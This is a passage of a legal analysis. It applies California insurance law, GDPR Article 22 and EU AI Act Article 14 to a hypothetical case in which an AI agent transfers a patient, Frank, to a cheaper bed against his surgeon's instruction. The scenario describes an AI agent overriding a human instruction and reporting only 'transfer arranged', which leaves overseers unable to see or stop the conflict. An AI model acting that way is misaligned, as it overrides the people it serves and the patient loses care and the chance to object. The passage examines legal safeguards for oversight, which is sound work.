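| GDPR, Article 22 | Depends on whether the agent or Frank made the decision | A person has to decide, unless Frank consented explicitly or a law allows otherwise |
| AI Act, Article 14 | If the agent is high-risk, someone has to be able to stop it | Probably nobody, if the insurer is private |

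California's act would protect the patient well against the refusal if state law covers his plan. It would also apply if the software approved the aged-care centre instead of the ward, because that would modify the surgeon's request. But the act regulates insurers and those who review care for them, so it would not apply if the hospital's own agent suggested a cheaper bed to free up the ward.

Under the GDPR, the hospital could argue that Frank chose the bed himself. He could reply that the agent had already made the important decision when it judged him fit to leave. If the vendor supplied that judgement as a score and the ward nearly always followed it, the SCHUFA ruling would support him. Because the agent used his health data, the hospital would then need his explicit consent or a suitable law. Agreeing to a price of $3,000 is not explicit consent to let software decide whether he is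 well enough to move. Even if he had given that consent, he could still ask for a person to step in, but he wouldn't have known he had a reason to, because he had never heard about the infection risk.

Article 14 would apply only if the agent counted as high-risk. The agent probably would count as high-risk if it were a medical device that needs outside assessment, or if a public authority used it to decide who is eligible for care. An agent that only books beds might not. The Act's list of high-risk uses also covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, but doesn't explicitly include a private insurer's decisions about claims.

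If the agent did count, the vendor couldn't rely on a message that read only "transfer arranged", because nobody could oversee the agent from that alone. The hospital would need a trained person with the authority to stop the agent. She could meet every requirement and still never look at Frank's file, since the Act doesn't require her to approve each transfer. His surgeon's instruction to keep him on the ward would go unread again unless the agent flagged the conflict or she happened to check.
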